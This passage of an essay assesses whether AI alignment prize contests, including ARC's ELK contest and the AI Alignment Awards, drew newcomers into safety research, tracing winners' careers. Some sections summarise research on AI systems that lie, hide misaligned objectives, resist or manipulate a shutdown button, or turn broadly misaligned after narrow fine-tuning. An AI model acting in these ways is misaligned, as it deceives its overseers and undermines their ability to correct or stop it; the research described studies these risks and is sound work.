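Turner finished his PhD in 2022 with a dissertation on why AI systems might tend to seek power, then returned to CHAI as a postdoctoral researcher. He is now a research scientist on Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team, and since 2023 he has also supervised junior researchers on a mentoring programme. He no longer believes that his prizewinning impact measure helps align very advanced AI, so his career fits the supporters' argument that a good researcher can be more valuable than the idea that first got them noticed. But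 most of the credit for finding him belongs to CHAI and the people who persuaded him to change subject. It is unclear how much the prize helped keep him in the field, since he had no research funding during the academic year when the money arrived.

If Turner, Demski (Garrabrant's colleague at MIRI) and the seven winners with institutional affiliations are excluded, at most five of the 14 winners could have been newcomers. One of those five, Wei Dai, had been writing online about the dangers of advanced AI for many years.

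### Would a longer prize have done better?

One commenter thought the sceptics were judging the contest far too early. The commenter assumed that a few researchers produce most of the valuable work in a field. A newcomer who could compete with them would need a long time to reach that level, and would invest the time only with good reason to expect a prize at the end. In the first year, the money would go to people who would have done the work anyway, which on its own is a waste. The benefit would come later, once promising outsiders had seen the prize paid out reliably and had time to prepare. The commenter therefore wanted organisers to commit in advance to several rounds, and admitted that this would take a lot of money and trust.

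The AI Alignment Prize never tested this. Its organisers announced each new round only when they published the results of the last, and they usually gave entrants two or three months, so nobody could have planned a year of study around it. A few signs suggest that more people were getting involved. After the first round, a reader reported putting real effort into alignment for the first time because the winners included someone the reader had argued with online as an equal. The reader had learned from the results that serious researchers wanted ideas from amateurs, and the money played no part. When the prize closed, one person was still working on an entry for the next round, and a PhD student had hoped to submit something later in the degree.

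Poor publicity may also have kept outsiders away. During the second round, the organisers admitted that they had not made it clear enough that the contest was continuing with more money. One reader of the first results had not realised that blog posts were eligible, although most of the winners had written only blog posts. A contest that people hear about mainly through LessWrong will mostly attract people who already read it, so the small number of newcomers among the winners is only limited evidence that prizes in general fail to attract outsiders.

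Still, the argument for patience would require a student to prepare for a year or more, unpaid, for a chance at a sum that would cover a few months' rent. The commenter who proposed a long commitment did not say how large the prizes would have to be. Another thought that prizes might work if they paid out often enough for a productive researcher to live on them, but they would then serve as a much less secure salary.

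### Slepnev's alternative

The exchange with Turner convinced Slepnev that the money would be better spent on "getting more people into the game". Turner and at least one other commenter had come to alignment by thinking about it for fun in their spare time, and the prize had mostly rewarded people further along. Since beginners need gradual rewards, Slepnev suggested a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring instead of a competition. Another commenter already considered AI safety camps, where beginners work on research in teams, a much better use of money than the prize.

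Slepnev drew on very few cases. A commenter, probably Turner, suggested surveying the applicants because one person's experience might not be typical. Turner's history still supports Slepnev, because an internship gave Turner the supervised start that a prize could not.

A later comparison by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, points to the same conclusion. In 2022 one of its researchers spent about 16 hours considering whether to set up a far larger alignment prize, worth tens of millions of dollars or more. One worry was that high salaries might work better. A salary buys close to full-time work, while a contest may buy ten hours of attention that lead to nothing further. But the researcher also hoped that brilliant people from other fields might become interested for the long term after trying a prize problem. An employer has to decide whom to hire before paying a salary, so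 the comparison favours salaries most when good candidates are already known.

Mentoring is also in short supply. Several people in the discussion wanted to pay for it, for example by giving a bonus to anyone who had substantially helped a newer researcher with an entry. Others replied that senior researchers' time was the scarcest resource in the field and that money would not create more of it, because mentoring takes time away from research. They proposed that mentors take groups instead of individuals, that beginners help each other, and that people from other fields teach general research skills. One commenter, apparently Kosoy, offered about four hours a week to newcomers interested in the learning-theoretic agenda but did not know how to reach them.

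The prize had also used some of this scarce time. In the early rounds the organisers emailed entrants individual comments, and Slepnev later published a summary of the typical advice. He thought the contest's main demand was on people's time, but still considered it a good way to spend money. He proposed closing it because it had stopped growing, which made it dispiriting to run, and he had no good ideas for changing that. He suspected that offering ten times as much money would mostly have attracted bad entries.

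Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize and asked readers to pester him if he had not done so within a month. Readers reminded him more than once, but he appears never to have published it. One of them later looked through everything he had posted since the promise and could not find it, and LessWrong's list of the contest's announcements does not include it either. The surviving discussion comes mainly from winners and people who followed the prize closely. The thirty or so who entered at the start and did not come back left hardly any record of what they did next.

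## What the winners of the 2022 ELK prize did next

ARC published the names of people who won money in its ELK contest, which lets readers compare their careers before and after. The ARC results post names 30 eligible winners, and *ELK First Round Contest Winners* adds two more, Scott Viteri and Holly Mandel. The 32 exclude Karnofsky, who was ineligible, and a winner who asked to remain anonymous. (ARC also gave 32 prizes, but this is a coincidence, since some people won more than once and others shared a prize.) A few winners could be missing from both lists, because the final results covered only the main groups of proposals, about 90% of what ARC received.

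Comparing the winners' careers before and after the prize requires three facts about each person: what they were doing in January 2022, their first safety position afterwards, and their latest known post. Public professional pages supply most of this for Sam Marks, Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer, Hoagy Cunningham and Jacob Hilton. Eight other winners were probably in the field already. The remaining 19 are untraced, but a search under their names might well turn up long careers in AI safety.

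A list of winners also leaves out most of the people who took part. ARC did not name the people behind its 24 honourable mentions, and 141 of the 197 proposals won nothing. ARC warned that not winning a prize "isn't a consistent signal" of a proposal's value and admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls. The figures below exclude entrants who won no prize but later took safety positions.

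### Winners who were already in the field

Eight winners are well known in AI safety and probably held safety positions when they entered: Carl Shulman, Abram Demski, Beth Barnes, Nate Thomas, Mary Phuong, and the team of Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar.

The evidence is better for some of the eight than for others. Demski was already a researcher at MIRI when he won the AI Alignment Prize in 2018. A few months after the ELK contest, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) listed Barnes as one of six mentors for MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with established ones. Kumar is almost certainly the "Ramana" whose ELK proposal ARC had answered with a counterexample before the contest opened, though that is evidence of interest in the problem, not of a paid job. The other five are on the list because of their reputations, so the figure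 of eight is a presumption.

John Maxwell is harder to classify. ARC had answered one of his proposals before the contest too, and a John Maxwell, very probably the same person, won money from the AI Alignment Prize. By 2022 he had been working on alignment problems for about four years. He still counts as a newcomer under the broad definition if nobody was paying him for this work, but he can hardly have discovered the subject through the contest.

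Viteri had also joined the discussion before he won. Davidad, a contributor who had received a retroactive prize when ARC announced the contest, wrote in a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that he thought he would have been only half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Viteri. He divided the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which the people could have joined. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first, because Davidad has not yet had the idea, and half the idea's value if he comes second, because he raises its chances from half to certain. The average is a quarter, so Davidad suggested that ARC give Viteri 25% of the prize, and he believed ARC had done so.

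At most 23 of the 32 winners were newcomers, excluding the eight presumed insiders and Hilton, who came from OpenAI. The equivalent figure for the AI Alignment Prize was at most five of 14. The ELK contest seems to have reached further outside the field, but its figure is much less certain because it includes all 19 untraced people, any of whom may have held a safety post in January 2022.

### Sam Marks

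Marks has the clearest record of what he did before and after the prize. He was a PhD student at Harvard when he received $20,000 in the first round for his proposal to penalise reporters whose answers jump. Marks writes in *Samuel Marks* that he studied p-adic Hodge theory and prismatic cohomology there. These are areas of pure mathematics between number theory and geometry, far from AI.

His first known safety position was a MATS fellowship in the summer of 2022. According to MATS's *Sam Marks* profile, his cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors from organisations including ARC, OpenAI and MIRI. He had won his ELK prize by mid-February, and applications to MATS closed on 22 May, so he could have mentioned the prize when he applied.

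MATS fellows began with several weeks of part-time reading and discussion, then spent eight weeks doing research in Berkeley under a mentor. They received $6,000 for completing the first stages and $16,000 at the end, slightly more in total than Marks's prize, and MATS also covered their expenses. The organisers believed that many potential researchers had the talent but lacked contacts, colleagues, financial security or a willingness to take risks. A $20,000 prize helps with money and perhaps with an introduction, but winners still have to find colleagues and a mentor themselves.

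MATS wanted applicants who knew the field about as well as someone who had finished an introductory course on AI safety. If Marks knew that much in May, he had either learned quickly since January or been reading about alignment before he entered the contest. He would count as a newcomer either way, because the definition depends on posts and grants, but the contest would have had less to do with his interest if he had been reading about alignment already.

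Marks finished his doctorate in May 2023 and became a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern University, where he worked on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. On his Harvard page, he wrote that he took up the subject hoping that such understanding would "somehow help" with aligning AI systems to human values. He did not mention the ELK prize. He now leads Cognitive Oversight, a safety research team at Anthropic.

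That job is close to the problem he won a prize for. MATS's *Samuel Marks* profile describes the team's goal as overseeing AI systems by looking for suspicious reasoning as well as bad answers. One problem it works on is detecting that a model is lying when its answers alone don't reveal it. The team uses both interpretability and methods that need no access to the model's internals, such as finding good ways to question it.

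ELK requires a more reliable method than a team working with existing models might need. Suppose researchers build a lie detector by recording a model's internal activity while it makes statements they know to be true or false. Like the reporter in ELK, the detector might learn what people believe instead of what is true. ARC's breaker would reject the method because of that possibility, but a team working with existing models might still use it if it catches most lies in practice.

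### Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer

Jermyn and Schiefer won a prize together for proposing to compress the predictor's state before it reaches the reporter. The compression would keep what the reporter needs to answer questions and discard whatever would let it reconstruct the camera's picture. Without that picture, the reporter should have difficulty predicting what a viewer would believe. ARC replied that the compressor could first work out what a person would believe about every question, then store only those beliefs. That would take up less space than an honest summary, which has to keep some facts that mean nothing to a person. ARC was not sure that any computer could do this efficiently, so it treated the possibility as an extra pessimistic assumption and awarded the proposal a prize.

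Jermyn was an astrophysicist who developed software for modelling how stars evolve and studied convection inside them. The Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D* profile lists him as a research fellow at its Flatiron Institute from 2019 to 2022. He then became an independent researcher on AI interpretability, safety and existential risk. Independent research counts as a safety position only if it is funded, for instance by a grant, and it is unclear whether his was.

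He later wrote a seven-part series of posts with Evan Hubinger (a MATS mentor in 2022) and others on the risks of AI models that predict the world. In March 2025 he posted Anthropic's research on tracing the internal steps a language model takes to reach its answers. He appears to work for Anthropic, so he has very probably held a safety position even if nobody paid for his independent research.

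Schiefer moved faster, but the evidence for this is weaker. The *Nicholas Schiefer* page on The Org, a website that collects staff profiles, lists him as a software engineer on Apple's iCloud until August 2020, a research assistant at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until August 2022, and a member of technical staff at Anthropic from May 2022. If these dates are right, he started at Anthropic about three months after the contest closed, while still at MIT. Hiring often takes weeks or months, so he may have been talking to Anthropic before he knew he had won.

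It is also less certain that his first job at Anthropic was a safety position. The title "member of technical staff" covers many kinds of research and engineering. He has worked on language-model safety and evaluations there, which is a fair reason to count him, but he could have started on something else.

Both men had been at Caltech, Jermyn as a physics student and Schiefer as an undergraduate researcher and teaching assistant. That may be why they entered the contest together. If so, a friendship could have influenced at least one of these moves as much as the prize did.

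### Hoagy Cunningham

Cunningham won with a version of the most popular strategy, in which the reporter has to be useful to a second AI. What he was doing in January 2022 is unknown. He later became a MATS fellow and was first author of a widely cited paper with Ewart and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The paper addressed a basic obstacle to understanding neural networks. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so nobody can give a simple account of what it does.

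One possible reason is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, which it could do by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern of activity spread across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model trained to find these directions. It learns to rebuild each state of the network by adding together a few patterns from a large set. If it works well, each pattern corresponds to something a person can name. MATS counts more than a thousand citations for the paper.

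A good set of named patterns would be something like a dictionary for a direct translator, but it would not satisfy ARC. In response to another group of ELK proposals, ARC had objected that a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of claims in its own language, putting each new claim wherever it happened to fit. No fixed part of the predictor's state would then represent the diamond, so a dictionary that depended on one could fail.

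Three of these four winners later worked on the same study. The *Adam Jermyn* page on GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, lists 19 authors for a March 2025 paper on auditing language models for hidden objectives, including Marks, Jermyn and "Hoagy", who is almost certainly Cunningham. A summary on LessWrong describes the study as a collaboration between Anthropic's alignment science and interpretability teams. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden, misaligned objective, then asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. Because the organisers had put the objective there themselves, they could check whether a team had found it, a check that ELK lacks.

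Authorship shows that Cunningham was still working on closely related questions three years after the contest. It does not prove employment at Anthropic, since outside researchers can contribute to a company's papers.

### The people ARC hired

Karnofsky had called the contest mainly a way to find researchers for ARC, so the most direct test of its recruiting is whether ARC hired any winners. The main example of a winner it hired is Hilton, who won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another.

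ARC credits him with a version of the idea of penalizing a reporter for using too many parts of the predictor's state. An honest reporter answers by looking up a few facts inside the predictor, whereas one that simulates what a person would believe has to know what the camera shows. ARC's counterexample was a case where working out what a person would believe takes less of the state than working out what is true.

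Hilton was already in the AI industry. MATS's *Jacob Hilton* profile lists a PhD in set theory, followed by work at OpenAI on scaling laws, interpretability and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. GreaterWrong lists several relevant posts by him after the contest, including one in August 2022 on how much data alignment would need in the long run. In October he and two co-authors posted a paper on what happens when training pushes too hard against an imperfect model of what people want. This work is alignment research by most standards, so it would be hard to call him a newcomer.

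He had joined ARC by June 2023 and has stayed there as a researcher, but before that he was already working in AI safety for another employer.

In December 2025 the Alignment Research Center listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Only Hilton is among the contest's named winners. The list shows how few of the winners joined the theory team and stayed, but not whether the contest helped recruit Lecomte, Wu or Winer, who could have entered without winning or read about ELK without entering.

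A second winner, Beth Barnes, worked for ARC outside that team. She led ARC Evals, which tested what AI systems could do and whether they were dangerous. It later became a separate organisation, METR, according to METR's *Paul Christiano* profile. Barnes must have joined after the contest opened, since ARC's only research staff then were Christiano and Mark Xu, but she was experienced enough to be mentoring others that summer. ARC therefore gained two good people from among the winners, though a lack of confidence or credentials was unlikely to have kept either of them out of AI safety.

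ARC's usual route, a visit of one to three months, is much more likely to lead to a hire. In 2023 ARC expected to invite around half of its visiting researchers to join full-time, whereas it made one theory hire from the 32 prize winners. The comparison is unfair to the contest, because many winners had other jobs that they may not have wanted to leave, and ARC wanted only one or two researchers in 2022. ARC also paused hiring in January 2024, so a winner who needed a couple of years to finish a degree may have found no job to apply for.

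### The totals

The five traced careers look like this:

| Winner | January 2022 | First known safety position after the contest | Latest known position | Later work close to ELK? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Marks | PhD student in pure mathematics | MATS fellowship, summer 2022 | Team lead at Anthropic | Yes |
| Adam Jermyn | Astrophysics fellow | Independent research if funded, otherwise Anthropic | Apparently Anthropic | Yes |
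| Nicholas Schiefer | Research assistant at MIT | Anthropic, May 2022 | Anthropic | Unknown |
| Hoagy Cunningham | Unknown | MATS fellowship, date unknown | Apparently Anthropic | Yes |
| Jacob Hilton | Probably OpenAI | ARC, by June 2023 | Researcher at ARC | Yes |

"Close to ELK" means work on identifying a model's knowledge or goals when its answers may not reveal them, or on theory for that purpose.

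Marks and Jermyn are newcomers by a strict count, which includes only people whose main occupation in January 2022 was clearly something other than AI safety. A loose count, which includes anyone traced who had no known safety position at the time, adds Cunningham and Schiefer, whose research subject at MIT is unclear. Hilton is in neither count.

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Traced newcomers | 2 | 4 |
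| Later took a safety position | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Held a safety position outside a frontier lab | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Latest known position is outside a frontier lab | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Later work is close to ELK | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Known newcomers who took a safety position, as a share of all 32 winners | 2 of 32 (6%) | 4 of 32 (13%) |

"4 of 4" is not a reliable success rate. The traced winners probably did better than the rest, because people who publish well-known research or lead a team at a large AI company are the easiest to find. The better denominator is the 23 winners who could have been newcomers. If none of the 19 untraced winners had a safety position before or after the contest, the share who moved into the field is 4 of 23, or 17%. If all 19 moved into it, the share is 100%. If, for example, five of the 19 were already in the field and seven of the other 14 later joined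 it, the share is 11 of 18, or 61%.

A thorough search would narrow this range but might not settle every case, because small grants may have no public record. The Long-Term Future Fund was a common source of first grants for independent researchers. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (*April 2023*, 2023) reported that the fund paid 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and that 52 of the grantees, about one in six, asked it not to publish a report on their grant. Someone who won an ELK prize, spent six months on a private grant and then returned to software engineering would look as if they had never joined the field.

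An earlier objection was that recruits may drift away from the neglected question a funder cares about. According to the last column of the first table, four of the five traced winners stayed close to ELK, including three of the four possible newcomers. This is better than a funder of ELK might have feared, even though the number is small and the definition of "close" is rather generous. It is less encouraging for anyone who agreed with Karnofsky that theory was the bottleneck, because Marks, Jermyn and Cunningham went into experimental work on real language models. Only Hilton stayed with the kind of theoretical research the contest had asked for, and he was the one who already had a career in AI.

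### Whether jobs at frontier labs should count

All four possible newcomers seem to have ended up at Anthropic, which some people in AI safety would not count as a success. Anthropic is a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote an essay titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (October 2026). One reason to agree is that safety researchers can make a lab's products more useful and so speed up the race to build stronger ones. Their presence can also reassure governments and the public more than the company's conduct deserves.

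The opposing view is that safety research has to happen at the companies building the systems. Researchers at a lab can look inside a new model before its release and may be able to change how the company trains the next one. They also have the computing power for experiments a university could not afford. Some people who have thought about the risks for years accept this view. Joe Carlsmith, who spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy and worked on questions about AI there, announced his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

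The effect of excluding lab jobs depends on whether we count people's earlier positions or their current ones. Marks and Cunningham would still count for their earlier positions, since both entered the field through MATS, which is not a lab, and Marks then worked at a university. Schiefer would drop out, and so would Jermyn unless somebody funded his independent research. That leaves one of two newcomers on the strict count and two of four on the loose one. If we count only current jobs, nobody remains on either count.

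Applying the exclusion consistently would also mean counting everyone who was doing safety work at a lab in January 2022 as a newcomer. Hilton, if he was still at OpenAI, would count as the contest's best recruit, an outsider who won a prize and then joined a non-profit. It makes more sense to apply the exclusion only to the jobs people take afterwards.

Some positions are also hard to classify. Christiano, who founded ARC, had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit, has since appointed him to its board and to the committee that governs safety and security across the company. He can influence a frontier lab in that role without doing research for it, and people who tell safety researchers to leave the labs might well want someone like him there.

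Counting a lab job as either one recruit or none may be too narrow. Someone who thinks that safety staff help a lab do harm should regard Marks's move to Anthropic as a loss, and should ask whether he would have stayed in mathematics without the contest. A funder who thinks that labs are the best place to do this work should regard the move as close to ideal. The two could disagree about whether ARC's $20,000 did any good even if they agreed on the facts of his career.

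## What the winners of later contests did next

The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards learned from the ELK contest. In *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas*, Akash Wasil praised ARC's problem for its clear pictures and for getting people to show how they think, but he found it long and too tied to ARC's own approach. He also noted that proposals usually took a long time to develop. He wanted a question that people could answer in a few hours or several hundred words, and the AI Alignment Awards, which he later helped run, asked for 500 words.

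### The AI Alignment Awards

Entrants to the AI Alignment Awards could write about goal misgeneralization, in which an AI skilfully pursues the wrong goal, or about the shutdown problem. The announcement listed three aims, with recruiting first, followed by raising awareness and making progress on the two problems. The organisers did not expect newcomers to solve either problem, but they expected that people who reasoned well about them would be suited to alignment research. ARC's contest rules had not mentioned jobs, so recruits count more clearly as a success for the Awards. But ARC had posts to fill, while the Awards announcement offered none, so promising entrants to the Awards had to find an employer elsewhere.

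The contest closed on 1 May 2023 and drew 118 submissions. The organisers had advertised up to $100,000 for exceptional work. The AI Alignment Awards results list seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totalling $61,000, and honourable mentions of $1,000. One reader of the announcement loved the 500-word limit because it did not reward effort for its own sake. The limit made the contest easy to enter but perhaps not to win, since at least five of the seven winning entries came with a longer document, one of them a full research paper.

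Ten people shared the final prizes, and the organisers named five more who received honourable mentions. Four of these 15 were a team of professionals, and a fifth, Elliott Thornley, had a safety fellowship before the contest closed, so at most ten could have been newcomers. That share is similar to the 23 of 32 in the ELK contest, and just as uncertain. Several of the ten, including Thane Ruthenis, Daniel Eth and Leon Lang, already had reputations in the field. Of the ten, only Jan Betley's career has been traced.

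### Elliott Thornley

Thornley won the largest prize and has worked on the same problem ever since. He was a doctoral student in philosophy at Oxford from 2019 to 2022. Most of the papers he lists on his Oxford staff page are about population ethics, which deals with questions such as whether a larger population can make up for worse lives.

Thornley then became a fellow at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered philosophers $60,000 to work on conceptual problems in the field from January to August 2023. The *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page records a draft paper by Thornley on 20 February, ten weeks before the contest deadline. He was a newcomer to the field only if he submitted his entry before the fellowship began.

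Thornley's entry starts with an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose a delivery robot expects a 50% chance that someone will press the button if it does nothing, 10% if it hides the button and 90% if it makes a nuisance of itself. A robot that would rather keep running will hide the button, and one that would rather be off will make a nuisance of itself. Earlier theorems suggested that the problem was hard for agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley proved that it remains hard under weaker conditions, and that more useful agents will try to influence the button in more situations.

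The proof also narrows the search for a solution, because a safe agent has to violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley chose to give up completeness, the condition that an agent either prefers one of any two options or regards them as exactly equal. People often violate it. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music may still be torn after the law firm adds $500 to its offer, which means they didn't regard the two options as exactly equal. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and he wants agents to have one between any two futures in which the button gets pressed at different times. The robot would still rather deliver ten parcels than eight in a day of a given length, but it would have no preference between a long day and a short one, however many parcels it could deliver in each. To train this, he would put the agent in the same situation many times and reward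 it for choosing the different lengths about equally often.

After the fellowship, Thornley became a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and he is now at MIT. *The Shutdown Problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a shorter, updated version of the solution in his contest entry, and *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) develops it further. According to his profile for the Future of Life Institute, the shutdown problem is still his main focus, and he and his co-authors have trained simple agents with his reward method. They are also testing whether training an AI to be indifferent between options could help prevent goal misgeneralization, the contest's other subject.

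In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) calls Thornley's statement of the problem a leading formulation, but thinks that arguments of this kind need substantial extra assumptions to support fears of an existential catastrophe. A robot that generally resists being switched off might still accept it when the alternative is disaster, for instance if it also cares about human welfare. Thorstad also argues that the proposed technical solutions would make AI systems perform much worse. Thornley's approach may be wrong or may reduce performance too much, but other philosophers now have to engage with it.

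One winner did several years of work on the shutdown problem, which is a lot for a funder who wanted more work in such a small area. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) describes the number of people working directly on corrigibility, the wider subject that includes the shutdown problem, as "vanishingly tiny".

The contest probably did not bring Thornley into AI safety, since his fellowship came first, as Turner's internship had. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that did not mention the contest, Thornley described himself as a philosopher who had "switched to working on AI safety full-time". When he decided to work on AI, he seriously considered broader philosophical questions, such as how an AI should combine its users' preferences, but rejected them because philosophers rarely settle such questions and AI researchers showed little interest in the answers.

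The contest might still have influenced Thornley's choice of problem. The Center for AI Safety's *Elliott Thornley* page lists the shutdown paper as fellowship research, and another fellow, Simon Goldstein, published drafts on corrigible and shutdown-seeking AI in May 2023. The fellows may already have been discussing the subject, but the contest had closed at the start of that month, so it could equally have prompted some of their work.

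### Jan Betley

Betley received only an honourable mention, for an entry on the shutdown problem. According to MATS's *Jan Betley* profile, he worked as a software developer for over a decade before moving into AI safety in 2023. The contest ran from late 2022 to May 2023, so he was probably still a developer, or just changing careers, when he entered. Of the people the organisers named, he is the most likely to have been new to AI safety.

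He went through ARENA, a course in the engineering skills needed for alignment research, and the Astra Fellowship, a paid research placement. He is now a researcher at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley run by Owain Evans.

There he helped to lead one of the best-known alignment studies of recent years, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Betley, Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke contributed equally, and Betley is listed first. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. According to their presentation, the researchers discovered this by accident, through an earlier project on whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. When they asked the model trained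 on insecure code whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no.

This work is closer to goal misgeneralization than to the shutdown problem, since training on a narrow task changed the model's behaviour much more broadly than anyone intended. A funder who cared only about shutdown would find Betley's later work much less useful than Thornley's.

The Astra Fellowship is a more likely explanation for Betley's job than the contest. Evans recommends the fellowship to people who want to join his team and expects to hire some of the fellows full-time. Betley's MATS profile mentions the fellowship but not the contest. His contest entry may have helped him get onto a course or into the fellowship, or it may have been one of the things he tried while changing careers.

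Organisers should still follow what runners-up do next. The judges put seven entries ahead of Betley's, so anyone who followed only the final winners would have missed him. Outsiders cannot look for similar cases among ARC's honourable mentions because they are unnamed, but ARC could have emailed each of them a year later with almost no effort.

One case cannot show that runners-up do as well as winners, since the other honourable mentions may have gone back to their previous work. The judges may also have been right about his entry, which was a short theoretical proposal. His later success was in experiments on language models, where ten years of programming must have helped a lot.

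Some entrants who are not among the named winners also joined public discussion afterwards. *Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem* is an edited contest entry and was its author's first post on LessWrong. It argues that every solution to the shutdown problem has to rely on an ad hoc construction. Anyone counting only prizes could easily overlook such an entrant, though publishing a first post is far less than taking a job in the field.

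### The other winners

Maximilian Snyder, who won $11,000, is the untraced winner a recruiter might most want to find. He proved that two reasonable-sounding rules for an agent that should be indifferent to shutdown contradict each other. The first rule is that, if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher average value. The second is that the agent should prefer an action that turns out better whether or not shutdown happens. A choice between four actions, with invented numbers, shows the conflict:

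| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 6 | 1 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 10 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 7 | 2 |

The first rule makes the agent prefer A to B (an average of 5.5 against 2.8) and C to D (8.2 against 2.5). The second makes it prefer B to C and D to A, because the preferred option is better in both columns. The agent's preferences therefore form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Nate Soares, one of the judges and the lead author of an early paper on corrigibility, expected the result to be useful for analysing proposed solutions. A short proof is also unusually good evidence for an employer, who can check it without knowing anything about the author.

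The careers of Ruthenis, Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa, Paul de Font-Reaulx and Elliot Nelson are also untraced, but their entries suggest how well they knew the field. Oitavén de Sousa compared his approach to ARC's work on explaining neural networks, and Ruthenis used the vocabulary of recent debates on LessWrong. De Font-Reaulx, who wrote about how people predict each other's values, seems more like the outsider the organisers hoped for, since he said his ideas needed to be better integrated with the alignment literature.

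Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen were the team of professionals. Their entry was a paper on using language models to write tests for other language models. They generated 154 sets of questions and found, among other things, that training on human feedback could make a model express a stronger desire to avoid being shut down. Perez was an adviser to the contest, so the organisers divided the $6,000 among the other three. Sceptics complain about awards like this because a research team has little need of a prize to start such work.

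### Whether the judges put academics off

When the organisers announced the contest, one reader warned that the panel would look "very weird to ML people". The reader had skimmed the four judges' publication records and found only one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference. Outsiders, the reader worried, might conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but could not find one senior researcher who took its ideas seriously. Sam Bowman, a language-model researcher, agreed that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look fishy to established researchers, even if the judging was fair and the entries were good. He admitted that a prize he was helping to run had some of the same problems, though its criteria were more precise and its panel was larger and more varied.

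The AI Alignment Awards organisers replied that they had chosen judges from among the few people who had thought hard about these two problems. Lauro Langosco had led the first paper on goal misgeneralization, and Soares had led the first on corrigibility. Several machine-learning researchers had given feedback before the launch, and none had called the panel extremely weird. The contest was not mainly for established researchers, and the organisers thought neither problem was defined well enough for precise marking. The first reader was not convinced, and guessed that more than 60% of people in their own lab would react badly if they looked up the judges.

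The reply defends the panel reasonably well as a way of judging entries, but is less convincing about the contest as a way of recruiting, because newcomers often depend on established researchers. A student who wants to switch to alignment may need a supervisor's approval, and a prize that the supervisor distrusts will not help. The results cannot show how many academics stayed away, because the organisers did not publish the entrants' backgrounds. The contest attracted at least one academic, Thornley, but he was a philosopher and was already part of the field.

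A researcher who had worked on corrigibility for years wondered how two of the judges would treat more modest proposals, because he associated them with the view that alignment requires a scientific revolution. He thought the technical side of corrigibility was mostly solved, and wanted essays on how to make companies use the existing methods. He volunteered to join the panel. With him as a judge, the contest might have recognized different people, perhaps more of them interested in policy.

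### Open Philanthropy's Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy, which funded the AI Alignment Awards, ran the AI Worldviews Contest in 2023 to find arguments that could change its own views about AI risk. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 submissions and six winning essays by eight people in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The six prizes totaled $225,000, more than three times the final prizes paid by the Awards, which drew a similar number of entries.

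Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared one of the two first prizes for an economic argument. People who expect AI to make them much richer soon, or to kill them, have little reason to save. If investors expected either, savings would be scarce and interest rates would be high. Rates were not high, so either the markets were wrong or transformative AI was not close. Several readers objected that everyone already knew investors were ignoring the possibility. One pointed out that AI might also lower rates by encouraging saving, for example if people expected to live longer or feared missing out on great wealth.

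Jason Schukraft, who wrote Open Philanthropy's announcement, said in the discussion under it that the winning essays had not moved the judges' views "a ton". The judges had looked for the best challenges to their position, so most of the winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges were. One winning essay put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals, below 1% by default.

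That makes the contest an odd recruiting tool, because someone who spends weeks arguing that AI is less dangerous than funders believe may end up with less reason to work on making it safe. But two of the eight winners, Quintin Pope and Michael Cohen, were well known in alignment research and probably already held safety positions. Cohen later revised his essay with Marcus Hutter, a winner of the earlier AI Alignment Prize.

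That leaves at most six newcomers: Halperin, Mazlish, Chow, Zach Freitas-Groff (another economist), David Wheaton and Alex Bates. Their later careers have not been traced, so it is not yet possible to say whether a contest without a recruiting aim brings in fewer people than one designed to recruit.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had helped run the AI Alignment Prize, asked in the discussion what anyone would now do with the essays. He expected most of the entrants' and judges' effort to go to waste, because readers could not tell which arguments the judges had found useful. Only the Forecasting Research Institute, which had received a separate $75,000 for a forecasting tournament on existential risk, used the discussion to recruit. It thanked Open Philanthropy for the prize and mentioned that it was hiring analysts.

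## Whether the contest changed anyone's career

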